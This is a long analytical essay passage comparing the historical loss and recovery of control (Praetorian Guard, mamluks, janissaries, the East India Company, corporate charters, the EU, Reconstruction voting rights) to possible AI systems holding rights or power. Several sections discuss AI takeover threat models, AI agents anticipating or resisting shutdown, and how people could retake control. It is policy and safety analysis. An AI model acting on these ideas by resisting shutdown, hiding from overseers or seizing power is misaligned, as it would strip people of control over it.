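A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which reverses the advantage of inaction. In the earlier example, the opponents of a law had a 40% chance of controlling each of three institutions and needed all three to repeal it. If the law needs renewal, they have to control only one:

chance of blocking renewal = 1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 78.4%

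This assumes that whoever controls an institution votes as expected when the date arrives, and the record of sunset clauses suggests otherwise. Parliament brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for only three years and has renewed it ever since, though it still formally expires every year. In 1974 Parliament passed temporary emergency powers against terrorism, which it kept renewing or replacing until it passed a permanent law in 2000. The US Congress put an expiry date on 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the September 2001 attacks. It made 14 permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

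Argentina may soon provide another example of a temporary law becoming permanent. Congress passed an emergency law on disability that expires on 31 December 2026, and people came to rely on the pensions and services it guaranteed. El Ocho's *El Senado dictaminó el nuevo proyecto de Discapacidad* (2026) reports that in November, Senate committees approved a bill that repeats almost all of the law without the time limit. Renewal may well be the right decision, both here and for income tax. But these cases show that an expiry date seldom removes something that organised groups or the government depend on.

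Some laws expire on schedule. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. Polls showed majority support for the ban, but its opponents were better organised than its supporters.

If that pattern held for AI, sunset clauses would be least effective for grants of rights, where people most needed them. By its expiry date, a grant would have organised defenders, including the companies' suppliers and staff, so Congress or Parliament would probably renew it. A ban would mostly benefit the general public, which might not notice it was about to lapse. A legislature could allow for this by giving grants short terms and capping how many companies could hold the status before the first renewal. With only 50 automated companies in the country, their owners and employees would be too few to decide the vote.

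## Soldiers who came to rule their masters

Suppliers, employees and perhaps the systems' own lawyers would defend a law protecting AI systems. Some past rulers had a harder problem, because the servants they wanted to dismiss were armed. Roman emperors and Egyptian and Ottoman sultans all recruited elite soldiers, paid them well and kept them close, and all lost control of them. Each force eventually came to an end, but only long after it had first killed a ruler.

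### The Praetorian Guard

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, set up the Praetorian Guard in 27 BC as his bodyguard. Historians disagree on whether its nine cohorts had 500 or 1,000 men each. A guardsman earned about three times as much as an ordinary legionary and served fewer years. The legions stayed outside Italy, which the history blog Executed Today describes as a hedge against military coups. But this left the Guard the strongest force near the emperor, especially after its commander moved the cohorts into a single camp at Rome in AD 23.

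In 41, officers of the Guard murdered the emperor Caligula. Guardsmen took his uncle Claudius to their camp and made him emperor. He gave each of them 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay, and later emperors had to offer similar bonuses. In 69 Vitellius, who had just won the throne in a civil war, dismissed guardsmen loyal to his rival and replaced them with his own troops. Many of the dismissed men joined the army of Vespasian, who overthrew Vitellius before the end of the year.

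Pertinax became emperor in 193 and tried to restore discipline. The guardsmen killed him on 28 March, after less than three months. They then shut themselves in their camp and listened to offers from two candidates (Johns, 2026, *The Day the Praetorians Sold the Roman Empire*). Pertinax's father-in-law offered 20,000 sesterces a man. Didius Julianus, a rich senator, won with 25,000. He failed to pay it, according to Coin World's *Year of Five Emperors*.

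The nineteenth-century historian Barthold Niebuhr didn't believe the two men had bid against each other. According to a biographical entry on Perseids, a digital classics site, though, few ancient events have better evidence, since the historian Cassius Dio was in Rome and attended the Senate that night. But Dio despised Julianus, and the reference entry *Didius Severus Iulianus Augustus, Marcus* notes that another ancient biography tells the story more neutrally. The soldiers almost certainly bargained over their bonus, whether or not it looked as much like an auction as Dio claimed.

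Three generals in the provinces claimed the throne. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, reached Rome first. Julianus was already dead. Severus ordered the guardsmen to parade unarmed and surrounded them with his own soldiers. He executed Pertinax's killers, banished the rest and filled a new Guard with his legionaries. The new Guard was loyal to Severus but not to his successors. It murdered the emperor Elagabalus in 222 and two more emperors in 238. Constantine dissolved the Guard in 312, after defeating a rival it had fought for.

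Every Roman emperor lived among several thousand armed men who could kill him. This was a more basic problem than the one the Greek historian Herodian identified in book 2 of his history, where he blamed the Praetorian Guard's later revolts on the failure to punish the murder of Pertinax and the sale of the throne. His explanation can't be complete, because Severus punished the murderers within months and guardsmen had been making emperors since AD 41.

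### The mamluks of Egypt

*Mamluk* means "one who is owned". From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought foreign boys, often Turkic horsemen from the steppe, converted them to Islam and trained them as cavalry. The rulers usually freed them after training and gave them income from land. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an essay that compares the mamluks to AI systems, describes two safeguards against the soldiers gaining lasting power. A mamluk's sons were born free and so could not become mamluks, and his land returned to the state when he died.

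Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, distrusted his relatives and bought about a thousand mamluks, or slave soldiers. He died in 1249, during a French invasion, and his widow hid his death until his son Turanshah arrived to take the throne. The mamluks played a leading part in defeating the French, and the Egyptians captured the French king in April 1250. But Turanshah promoted his own followers and threatened the senior mamluks, who killed him on 2 May. One of Turanshah's relatives marched from Syria to recover Egypt, but the mamluks defeated him the following year.

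The rule that sons could not inherit remained in force after the dynasty it was meant to protect had fallen. The mamluks now bought and trained new boys for themselves, and by the essay's count they supplied 47 sultans in 267 years. They often overthrew a sultan, but another mamluk usually replaced him. In 1498 a young sultan tried to arm black slaves with guns as a counterweight to the mamluks. They made him disband the unit and killed him later that year.

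The Ottoman sultan Selim I conquered Egypt in 1517 and hanged the last mamluk sultan. But he needed people who could collect taxes and keep order, so he left many mamluks in place and made one of them governor. By the eighteenth century, mamluk leaders were running Egypt again. An Ottoman expedition drove the most powerful of them out of Cairo in 1786, but the troops left to fight Russia, and the mamluks were back by 1791.

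Muhammad Ali, who came to Egypt with Albanian troops in Ottoman service, finally destroyed the mamluks. He became governor in 1805. On 1 March 1811 he invited the leading mamluks to a ceremony in Cairo's citadel, where his soldiers trapped them in a narrow passage and killed several hundred. By some estimates, his troops killed as many as 3,000 more mamluks and their relatives across Egypt in the following week. The Ottoman sultan gained little from this, because Muhammad Ali's army invaded Ottoman Syria in 1831 and his family held the throne of Egypt until the 1950s.

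### The janissaries

The Ottomans also had slave soldiers, an infantry corps called the janissaries. Officials took boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and raised them as the sultan's slaves. At first the janissaries could not marry or trade while they served, so that they would have no loyalties outside the corps. Over time they did both, and enrolled their sons. The corps grew from under 14,000 men in 1574 to more than 37,000 in 1609. Its members paid few taxes and expected a bonus from every new sultan.

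Osman II blamed the janissaries for a disappointing war against Poland. In 1622 he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, and the soldiers suspected he really meant to raise a new army in the provinces. They revolted before he could leave Istanbul and killed him when he was 17.

The Ottoman sultan Selim III, who came to the throne in 1789, built an army to rival the janissaries. His New Order troops had European training and numbered more than 20,000 by 1806. That year he tried to station them in the Balkans, but local notables and janissaries forced them to withdraw. In May 1807 soldiers guarding the Bosphorus rebelled, the janissaries joined them, and the empire's chief cleric took their side. Selim disbanded his new army in the hope of keeping his throne, but he lost it. An army marched to restore him in 1808, and his successor had him killed before it could reach him.

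The same army put Selim's cousin Mahmud II on the throne. His chief minister quickly revived the new troops, and the janissaries rose again in November 1808. The minister died in the fighting, and Mahmud gave up the new troops. He kept his throne mainly because he had ordered the death of his half-brother, the deposed sultan, which left no other living male in the dynasty to replace him.

Mahmud spent the next 18 years preparing. He promoted officers he trusted within the janissaries, won over senior clerics, strengthened the artillery and weakened the provincial notables who had helped defeat Selim. In May 1826 he announced a modern unit made up of janissaries and had their officers sign their consent. The corps revolted in June, as he may well have expected. On 15 June Mahmud's gunners shelled and burned the janissaries' barracks in Istanbul, with support from clerics and many residents.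 Historians commonly put the dead at 6,000 or more. The corps had about 135,000 names on its rolls, though many belonged to shopkeepers and craftsmen who rarely served. Much of what historians know about that day comes from an account that Mahmud commissioned from his court historian.

Mahmud regained control of his soldiers by destroying the janissaries, but this left the empire with a half-trained army when it badly needed experienced troops. Russia declared war in 1828, and the next year its forces reached Edirne, about 240 kilometres from Istanbul. In 1832 Muhammad Ali's forces defeated the new Ottoman army too.

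### What successful rulers did differently

| Force | First ruler it killed | End of its power | Years between | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Praetorian Guard | Caligula, 41 | 312 | 271 | Constantine, after winning a civil war |
| Mamluks | Turanshah, 1250 | 1811 | 561 | Muhammad Ali, a governor from a different force |
| Janissaries | Osman II, 1622 | 1826 | 204 | Mahmud II, from the same dynasty |

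All three endings depended on a rival force, which is unsurprising because a ruler can hardly disarm thousands of unwilling soldiers without other soldiers. The failures are more informative. Pertinax, Turanshah and Osman each let his soldiers see that they were in danger before he had enough troops to protect himself, which gave the soldiers a strong reason to strike first.

Selim III's defeat shows that a rival force may not be enough. He had more than 20,000 trained men but lost because the chief cleric and many notables opposed him and he would not order his troops to fight. Mahmud had the artillery, but he also had the support of the clerics, much of the city and some of the janissaries' commanders. In terms of the five conditions for regaining control, Selim had the means but lacked agreement to use them.

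Successful rulers also hid their intentions. Severus called the guardsmen to a parade, Muhammad Ali held a ceremony, and Mahmud presented his new unit as a reform that the janissaries had accepted. None of them offered a settlement, perhaps because soldiers who had killed earlier rulers would have had little reason to trust the offer.

The rulers who lost control rarely got it back. Pertinax was dead before Severus reached Rome, and Turanshah's family never ruled Egypt again. The Ottoman dynasty regained control, but only after the janissaries had killed one sultan and helped depose others. It may have mattered little to ordinary Egyptians whether the sultan was a prince or a former slave, since they had no say under either. *al-Mamluk Takeover* points out that Cairo flourished under the mamluks and quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun's praise for them, though he had held office under their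 sultans. Citizens of a democracy would have much more to lose if control passed to AI systems, or to a general who defeated those systems and then kept power.

### The problem of picked cases

Collecting only stories of soldiers who rebelled can make soldiers in general look untrustworthy. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that pairs possible failures of superintelligent AI with historical disasters, uses all three forces in a section on mercenaries. Its author reports writing it with extensive help from AI. The section's other examples include the soldiers who nearly destroyed Carthage after it delayed their wages, and Russia's Wagner Group, which marched towards Moscow in 2023. The essay leaves out hired soldiers who stayed loyal, since they would not serve its purpose. Hundreds of Swiss Guards, for instance, died defending Louis XVI's palace in 1792.

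The Wagner case counts against the idea that recovery takes generations. The rebellion ended within a day, its leader died in a plane crash two months later, and the Russian state took over much of his organisation. Recovery can also be fairly peaceful. The English army purged Parliament in 1648 and made its commander head of state, but it disbanded in 1660 and 1661 after Parliament raised taxes to pay the soldiers what it owed them. There was no massacre, though force still mattered because part of the army had sided with Parliament.

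Yuval Noah Harari used an even less certain example at Davos in January 2026, according to TeamDay's summary, *Yuval Noah Harari*. He told the story of Vortigern, a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and lost his country to them. Harari argued that leaders understand this danger with human mercenaries but not with AI. The summary calls the story a myth, and the surviving versions were written long after the events. The story illustrates the danger, but it isn't evidence of how often such bargains fail.

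### The conquistadors

Another comparison is with small groups of outsiders who conquered much larger societies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) starts with Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. In 1521 he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized several major ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

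Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors had better technology and strategy than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. They also won while fighting among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's side later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might take over without miraculous weapons, and that several might do so while competing with one another. In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as largely a matter of persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing in more allies.

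Some readers objected that disease explained much of the conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo at first conceded that a small force might need a period of chaos to succeed, but changed his mind after reading three histories. He also notes that plague played no part in Afonso's success. Whether chaos is necessary matters for AI because a society already in crisis is easier to take over than a stable one.

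He also responds to the objection that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such conquests by people from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, and he had predicted that a third example existed before he found Afonso. But in the talk, he mentioned perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He thought there had probably been failed attempts to conquer India too, but didn't know how many. His examples show that a small force can win, but nobody can work out how often without counting the failures.

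*Predictions questions about conquistadors* records predictions, with levels of confidence, made before reading the histories. One gives only a 20% chance of correctly ranking steel armour, horses, steel weapons and guns by importance. Recording predictions first makes it harder to reinterpret the evidence afterwards, but it doesn't prevent bias in the choice of cases. *Cortes, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* adds that the comparison rests on assumptions that may not hold, including that developers fail to give AI systems the right goals and that some systems expect to grow weaker relative to others.

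### How AI systems differ from soldiers

Soldiers grow old, so a ruler who controls recruitment can gradually replace an army. The Egyptian dynasty lost this advantage when the mamluks began to choose their own recruits, and the Ottoman sultans lost much of it when janissaries enrolled their sons. Copies of an AI model don't age, but developers replace their models far faster than armies replace their soldiers. As long as people decide how to train the next model, they can change AI systems more quickly than a sultan could change his army. They would lose this advantage if AI systems trained their successors and nobody could check the results.

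Rulers could also exploit divisions among their soldiers. Muhammad Ali benefited from constant feuds between Mamluk leaders, and Mahmud had allies inside the janissary corps. Copies of one AI model may be harder to turn against one another, unless they work for rival owners, because they have no family or faction to favour and no career to protect.

Rulers could also influence soldiers through pay. They could bribe them, outbid a rival for them or pension them off, and within a few decades a pensioned soldier was no threat. A copy of an AI system needs chips and electricity instead of wages, and people who control the supply can cut it off without negotiating. But an AI system with no use for money can't be bought off, and a stored copy is as capable when somebody restarts it as when it was stopped.

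Governments would find it harder to plan in secret than the successful rulers did. Mahmud could talk to his gunners and clerics without janissaries present. If AI agents handled a government's messages and schedules, they might learn of a planned shutdown before the officials who had to carry it out. Officials could plan on paper, or agree on shutdown rules while the systems were still under control and secrecy mattered less.

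Delay is also more dangerous with AI. The janissaries were no better at fighting in 1826 than in 1808, and arguably worse, so Mahmud lost little by waiting. AI systems could become much more capable in 18 months, let alone 18 years. But switching off a computer doesn't require a massacre. If AI systems can't suffer, any deaths would come only from their resistance or from the loss of the services they provide.

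If people sent other AI systems against the ones they had lost control of, the hardest problem would be controlling the new systems afterwards. Severus's new Guard was killing emperors within 30 years, and in 1876, fifty years after the end of the janissaries, commanders of the reformed Ottoman army helped to depose a sultan. Tlaxcala, a city-state that had long fought the Aztecs, supplied many of the allies who helped Cortés destroy the Aztec empire. Its people then lived under Spanish rule for three centuries, although they kept some privileges.

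People might reduce this risk by using systems that are good at one task, such as finding hidden copies, but could not run a country or train a successor. They could also take the final step themselves. For example, an AI system might identify the data centres that had to close, and engineers would cut the power by hand. Mahmud's guns worked against the janissaries because the gunners did not answer to the corps.

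## Companies and constitutional rights: what governments took back

Unlike the soldiers in these stories, who held power because they were armed, companies and public bodies usually hold it under a law or court ruling. A government that wants that power back has to change the law, break it, or buy out whoever benefits from it. Legal authority to act has sometimes been enough, but in the American South after the Civil War it was of almost no use for most of a century.

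### The East India Company

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I chartered a group of London merchants, the East India Company, to trade with Asia. Their monopoly was for 15 years, according to New World Encyclopedia's *East India Company*. At first they traded from ports in the Mughal Empire. The Company took control of Bengal after winning a battle at Plassey in 1757. From 1765 it collected the taxes there and used them to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax.

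The Company eventually employed more than 250,000 soldiers, according to World History Encyclopedia. Historians often describe its army as twice the size of Britain's in about 1803. That comparison makes the Company's army look relatively larger than it usually was, because Britain had just cut its forces during a short peace with France. By 1813 the British army also had about 250,000 men. Even so, a private business had about as many soldiers as the state that had chartered it. But the Company's soldiers were months away by sea, while its directors and most of its shareholders lived within reach of Parliament.

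Parliament got its first real opportunity when the Company ran out of money in 1772 and asked for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. FIBIS's *East India Company Acts of Parliament* records that the governor of Bengal became governor-general, with authority over the Company's other territories, and that Parliament appointed a council of four to assist him. The council could outvote him. Ministers also gained the right to see the directors' letters from India about government and revenue.

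The same act made it harder for rich people to multiply their votes. Basildon Heritage explains that until 1773, shareholders' meetings influenced policy in India, and anyone could buy votes at them by buying shares. Each holding of £500 carried one vote, so large investors split their shares into £500 parcels and lent them to friends before a meeting. Parliament raised the minimum to £1,000 and made new shareholders wait a year before voting. Schwitzgebel's waiting period for duplicated AI systems would work much the same way.

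In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox tried to hand the government of India to commissioners named by Parliament. The East India Company campaigned against his bill as an attack on its charter. George III let the lords know that he would treat anyone who voted for the bill as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government. William Pitt, the next prime minister, consulted the Company's directors before passing a milder act in 1784. It set up a Board of Control through which ministers could direct the Company's political and military decisions. The directors kept control of its trade and most appointments, but the shareholders could no longer overturn the directors' decisions.

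Pitt's act also declared that conquest in India was repugnant to the wishes of the nation, but the governors-general continued to conquer territory. Parliament had authority over the Company's directors decades before it could control their agents. A letter from London could take six months to arrive, so a war might end before an order to avoid it reached India. By 1856, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, the Company and its local allies ruled the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas and much of Burma.

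From 1793 Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter for only 20 years at a time, and it could demand concessions at each renewal. In 1813 it opened the India trade to other merchants and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories. In 1833 it took away the Company's last monopoly, on tea from China, and gave the Board of Control full authority. The Company stopped trading and became little more than a managing agency for the government of India. The 1853 renewal set no new term, which left Parliament free to end the arrangement at any time.

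In 1833 Parliament guaranteed the Company's shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year for at least 40 years, paid by taxpayers in India. This gave the shareholders little reason to fight for the Company's remaining powers. The guarantee is also why the Company continued to exist in name until 1874.

In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled against its rule, and its forces suppressed them with great brutality. The next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown. The Company had lost control of its own soldiers, much as the sultans had, and this gave Parliament a reason to finish what it had begun 85 years earlier.

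Parliament never had to fight the East India Company's army. The officers were British subjects, many of whom hoped to retire to Britain, and the Company depended on Parliament for its charter and sometimes for money. A legislature would have less leverage over an AI-run company that needed neither a charter renewal nor a loan. The transfer of power to the Crown gave people in India a different foreign ruler, and they did not regain control of their own government until 1947.

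### Charters that could not be changed

An American court ruling nearly deprived the states of the leverage Parliament had used. George III had chartered Dartmouth College in 1769, and in 1816 New Hampshire's legislature tried to turn it into a state university by adding trustees of its own choice. The existing trustees resisted. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court ruled that the charter was a contract. The Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, so New Hampshire could not rewrite the charter without the college's consent. A government that granted a charter could apparently bind every later legislature.

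One of the judges, Joseph Story, suggested in a separate opinion that a state could reserve the power to change a charter when granting it. States quickly did so, as the Center for American Progress' *The Corporate Power Reset That Makes Citizens United Irrelevant* recounts. The think tank wants states to use this power against corporate political spending, so it reads the law as an advocate would, but the early cases it relies on are well established.

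A *reservation clause* works in three steps:

1. The legislature writes into its company law, or the state's constitution, that it may amend or repeal that law at any time.
2. Later changes apply to existing companies as well as new ones.
3. Whoever forms a company under the law, or buys shares in one, accepts this condition.

If a charter is a contract, a state's reserved power to change it is one of the contract's terms, so the state does not breach the contract by using that power. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1892, when it held that an Ohio gas company had agreed to the reserved power by accepting its charter.

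Courts have upheld even severe uses of these clauses. Massachusetts repealed the charter of a small Boston freight railway in 1872 and let a new company take over its tracks. The Supreme Court upheld the repeal ten years later, ruling that a legislature "need give no reason for its action in the matter". In other cases, it let states change how shareholders elected a company's directors and make street railways carry police officers for free.

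Clauses that let a government repeal a company's charter have limits too. Repeal ends the company's powers but does not confiscate its property. In the Boston case, the Court said that the railway still owned its land, equipment and claims for the benefit of its shareholders and creditors, and that the new company had to pay for the tracks. The clause also has to be in the charter from the start; Dartmouth's charter had none, and the college is still private.

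A reservation clause also cannot stop companies from leaving. The Center for American Progress cites New Jersey's 1913 restrictions on holding companies as proof of what states can do. But many companies moved to Delaware, and New Jersey soon repealed most of the restrictions, as one would expect when states compete for charters. States can partly address this through their rules for outside companies. Florida, for instance, gives a Delaware company no powers in Florida that it denies to Florida companies. Such a rule could restrict what an AI-run company does in Florida, but not what its servers do elsewhere.

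A legislature that granted legal status to AI systems, or to companies run by them, could copy all three steps. It should also list the powers it grants, because the Supreme Court held in 1837 that any ambiguity in a charter counts against the company. Under a reservation clause, opponents of the status would still have to assemble a majority to repeal it, whereas an expiry date would end it automatically. The legislature could use both, and the reservation clause would let it act at once if something went wrong in the first year of a ten-year term.

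Reservation clauses also give some evidence that people will trust a right that a legislature can revoke, as AI systems would have to in Salib and Goldstein's bargain. American companies have operated under these clauses since the nineteenth century, and investors have still put trillions of dollars into those companies because legislatures seldom use the power harshly. But investors had generations of legislative restraint to judge by, and the first AI systems with such rights would have no comparable record.

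### Rights that judges added

A state can use a reservation clause to defend itself against a claim that it broke a contract, but it's much less clear that the clause works against a claim that the state violated a constitutional right. American companies have gained many such rights through court rulings.

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 to protect people freed from slavery, forbids states to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a tax dispute, the chief justice said before the lawyers' arguments that all the judges believed the clause applied to corporations. The Court then decided the case on another ground and did not explain the remark. But the court reporter included it in the published summary, and later judges treated the question as settled. By 1912 the Court had decided 312 cases about corporations'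 rights under the amendment and 28 about the rights of Black Americans, according to figures cited by the legal scholar Adam Winkler.

Companies gained rights to political speech much later. In 1978 the Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending in referendums. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), it struck down a federal ban on independent election spending by companies and unions, though they still cannot give money directly to federal candidates.

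Montana banned corporate election spending in 1912, after rich mine owners known as the Copper Kings had dominated its politics. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012, though nobody in Montana had voted to repeal it (Thomas, 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*). Legislators could not restore it without a constitutional amendment or a change of mind by the Court.

Outside groups reported spending $144 million independently on federal elections in 2008 and $4.21 billion in 2024, according to the Center for American Progress. The Associated Press's *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling* (2026) gives a similar total for 2024 but an increase of almost 12 times rather than 28, presumably because it counts more kinds of spending in 2008. Much of the money came from rich individuals, so neither figure measures the influence of companies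 alone.

Campaigners are now trying to use reservation clauses to get around the ruling. Moore (2025), in *Transparent Election Initiative*, describes a plan to shorten the list of powers that states grant to companies. He argues that courts have protected companies' right to use the powers they have, but no court has ruled that a state must give them the power to spend on elections. If a state withheld that power, the right would not cover election spending.

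Hawaii adopted the plan in May 2026, although its attorney general's office warned that the law would be difficult and expensive to defend. In November about 65% of Montana's voters approved a similar measure. A company that breaks the Montana law loses privileges such as limited liability. La Nación's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* reports that opponents sued on election night, 18 minutes before the result was called. Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* (2026) reported in March that supporters in 23 states were working on such limits.

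The main legal objection is the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, which bars a government from offering someone a benefit on condition that they give up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse them the benefit altogether. Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the plan is sound company law but would violate it. The law firm Holtzman Vogel also sees a clear conflict with *Citizens United* (*Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*).

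The plan's supporters reply that founders and shareholders give up nothing, because they can still spend their own money on politics. They add that a court can strike out a restriction but cannot write a new power into a state's company law. Judges may care more about the law's effect than its wording, however. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled that Arkansas could not revoke an out-of-state company's licence for taking a dispute to federal court. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), published by a group that supports Hawaii's law, reports that by mid-November 2026 a federal judge was considering two lawsuits against the law and had not yet ruled on whether to block it.

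If Hawaii wins, a legislature could give AI-run companies economic powers and withhold political ones. If it loses, legislators who grant a limited form of personhood can't be sure it will stay limited. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) suggests that the simplest route to AI personhood in practice may be to treat an AI system's output as the protected speech of the company behind it. Judges could then add rights that no legislature had considered, and a reservation clause might not be enough to remove them.

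### The European Union and the price of leaving

Governments can also lose control of public bodies they set up themselves. In *The Path to European Integration* (1994), a working paper published in revised form in 1996, the political scientist Paul Pierson argues that this happened to the member states of what is now the European Union. They lost control gradually and for ordinary reasons, he argues, even though they wrote the treaties and kept the most important votes.

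Politicians care more about the next election than about powers their successors may miss. Their decisions also have unintended effects, especially once joint policies cover everything from farm prices to car exhausts and ministers have to leave the details to officials and judges. New governments have different aims but inherit a large body of European law that they cannot rewrite alone. People and businesses also make long-term plans around the existing rules, which makes those rules more expensive to abandon.

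Pierson finds the same pattern in the US Senate. State legislatures originally chose senators and expected them to represent the states' interests. Over the following century, senators gradually freed themselves from the legislatures' oversight. The Seventeenth Amendment, which gave the choice to voters in 1913, mostly confirmed a loss of control that had already happened.

Governments could in principle learn from their mistakes and take powers back. Pierson's account gives three reasons why this is hard. The first is resistance from the bodies themselves, since the European Commission and the Court of Justice have their own interests and considerable expertise. In 1964, for example, the Court ruled that European law took precedence over national law, although the founding treaty did not say so. Sunk costs are another obstacle. The third is the voting threshold, because every member has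 to agree to change the treaties. Suppose that each government independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to a reform:

chance that all 12 members agree = 0.95¹² ≈ 54%

chance that all 27 members agree = 0.95²⁷ ≈ 25%

The European Union had 12 members when Pierson wrote and has 27 now. Governments bargain and influence one another, so their chances of agreeing are not independent. But if a treaty on AI required unanimity, agreement would still become harder to reach as more countries joined.

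Governments can avoid some of this by giving away less power, since a country that has only agreed to compare its policies with its neighbours' has little to take back. *Beyond the Community Method* uses Pierson's account to ask why governments accepted binding European law on monetary and fiscal policy but chose looser coordination on employment and social policy.

In 1994, Pierson considered it "virtually unthinkable" that a member would leave the European Union. Britain voted to do so in June 2016, by 52% to 48%, and left on 31 January 2020. Pierson underestimated the chance of an exit, but he was right that it would be expensive. The British government put its financial settlement with the EU at roughly £30 billion. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, assumes that productivity will eventually be 4% lower than if Britain had stayed, though some economists dispute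 this.

Britain also remained under thousands of European rules after it left, because Parliament kept them as domestic law to avoid legal gaps. In 2022 ministers proposed letting nearly all of them expire at the end of 2023 unless someone decided to keep them. They abandoned that deadline a few months before it arrived and repealed about 600 rules instead.

Britain could leave the European Union because it had kept its own parliament, courts, civil service and currency throughout its 47 years of membership. Since 2009 the treaties had also contained a procedure for leaving. A country that had handed its tax office to an AI system would have to rebuild the office before it could take back control of tax collection.

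### Rights that nobody enforced

After the American Civil War, constitutional amendments gave formerly enslaved people rights that white Southerners then took from them by violence and fraud. This was a grave wrong. The comparison concerns only whether written rights hold without enforcement, and is not meant to liken freed people to machines.

Three US constitutional amendments abolished slavery in 1865, guaranteed citizenship and equal protection in 1868, and in 1870 barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Black people were a majority in South Carolina and Mississippi and about half the population of Louisiana. While federal troops protected elections, Black men voted in large numbers and won hundreds of seats in state legislatures.

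White opponents organised armed groups to stop them. On Easter Sunday 1873, one group attacked Black men defending the courthouse in Colfax, Louisiana. It killed at least 60 people, and perhaps 150, many after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors won three convictions, but the Supreme Court overturned them in 1876, partly because it held that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states and not private individuals. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect the last Republican governments in the South. White minorities then held power in states where most people were Black.

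Southern states later wrote the exclusion into law without mentioning race. Louisiana's 1898 constitution required voters to prove that they could read and write or that they owned property. It exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867, nearly all of whom were white.

| Year | Black voters registered in Louisiana |
|---|---:|
| 1896 | 130,334 |
| 1900 | 5,320 |
| 1904 | 1,342 |

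The number fell by 99% in eight years while the Fifteenth Amendment, which protected the right to vote, stayed in force. The courts offered little help. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Black voters, partly because it doubted an order would work if most white people in the state were determined to defy it. It told the plaintiffs to seek help from the state or the political branches of the federal government, although they could not vote for either.

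After decades of organising by Black Americans, many of whom risked their lives, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. It allowed federal officials to register voters themselves and made several states get approval before changing their voting rules. In Louisiana, the share of eligible Black residents who were registered rose from about 32% to about 59% by 1967. The constitutional right dated from 1870, but federal officials were now enforcing it.

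A constitutional guarantee that people keep the final say over AI systems could fail in the same way if those systems did most of the enforcing, as in the earlier case of the state administered by AI. The guarantee would also need courts willing to give orders that powerful people opposed. A human majority would not be enough, since Black majorities in the South lost control of their governments to people with more weapons, land and money.

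### The cases against the five conditions

The table also covers the soldiers' cases. It is written from the point of view of whoever had lost control, who in Louisiana were the Black citizens who lost the vote. "Late" means that a condition failed for a long time but held by the end. Some entries are debatable.

| Who lost control, and of what | Noticed | Agreed to act | Had the means | Could bear the loss | Had legal authority | Time to recovery |
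|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman emperors: the Praetorian Guard | Yes | Late | Late | Yes | Yes | 271 years |
| Rulers of Egypt: the mamluks | Yes | Late | Late | Partly | Yes | 561 years, under a new dynasty |
| Ottoman sultans: the janissaries | Yes | Late | Late | Partly | Yes | 204 years |
| English Parliament: its army | Yes | Late | Late | Yes | Partly | 12 years |
| Russian government: the Wagner Group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 day |
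| British Parliament: the East India Company | Partly | Late | Yes | Yes | Yes | 85 years |
| American states: company charters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Late | A few years, for new charters only |
| American legislatures: corporate election spending | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | None after 16 years |
| Britain: powers given to the European Union | Yes | Late | Yes | Partly | Yes | 47 years |
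| Black citizens of Louisiana: the vote | Yes | Late | Late | Not at issue | Yes, on paper | 67 years |

These cases are not a random sample, so an average of the last column would mean nothing. The agreement column is more useful. People usually had the legal authority long before they agreed to use it, and often a crisis, such as a bankruptcy, a rebellion or a lost war, led them to agree.

The column on noticing shows how limited the comparison is. Emperors knew that the Guard could kill them, and Black citizens knew who had taken their votes. Parliament often learned of events in India months late, but it always knew who ruled there. People who lost control of AI systems might not know it, and there is very little historical evidence about how they would find out.

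Another difference is that AI systems could multiply much faster than the Company grew. Parliament could wait 20 years for the next charter renewal because the Company grew only as fast as it could add soldiers and ships. If the number of AI copies doubled every six months, as in the earlier voting example, it would grow 16-fold during one two-year term of Congress.

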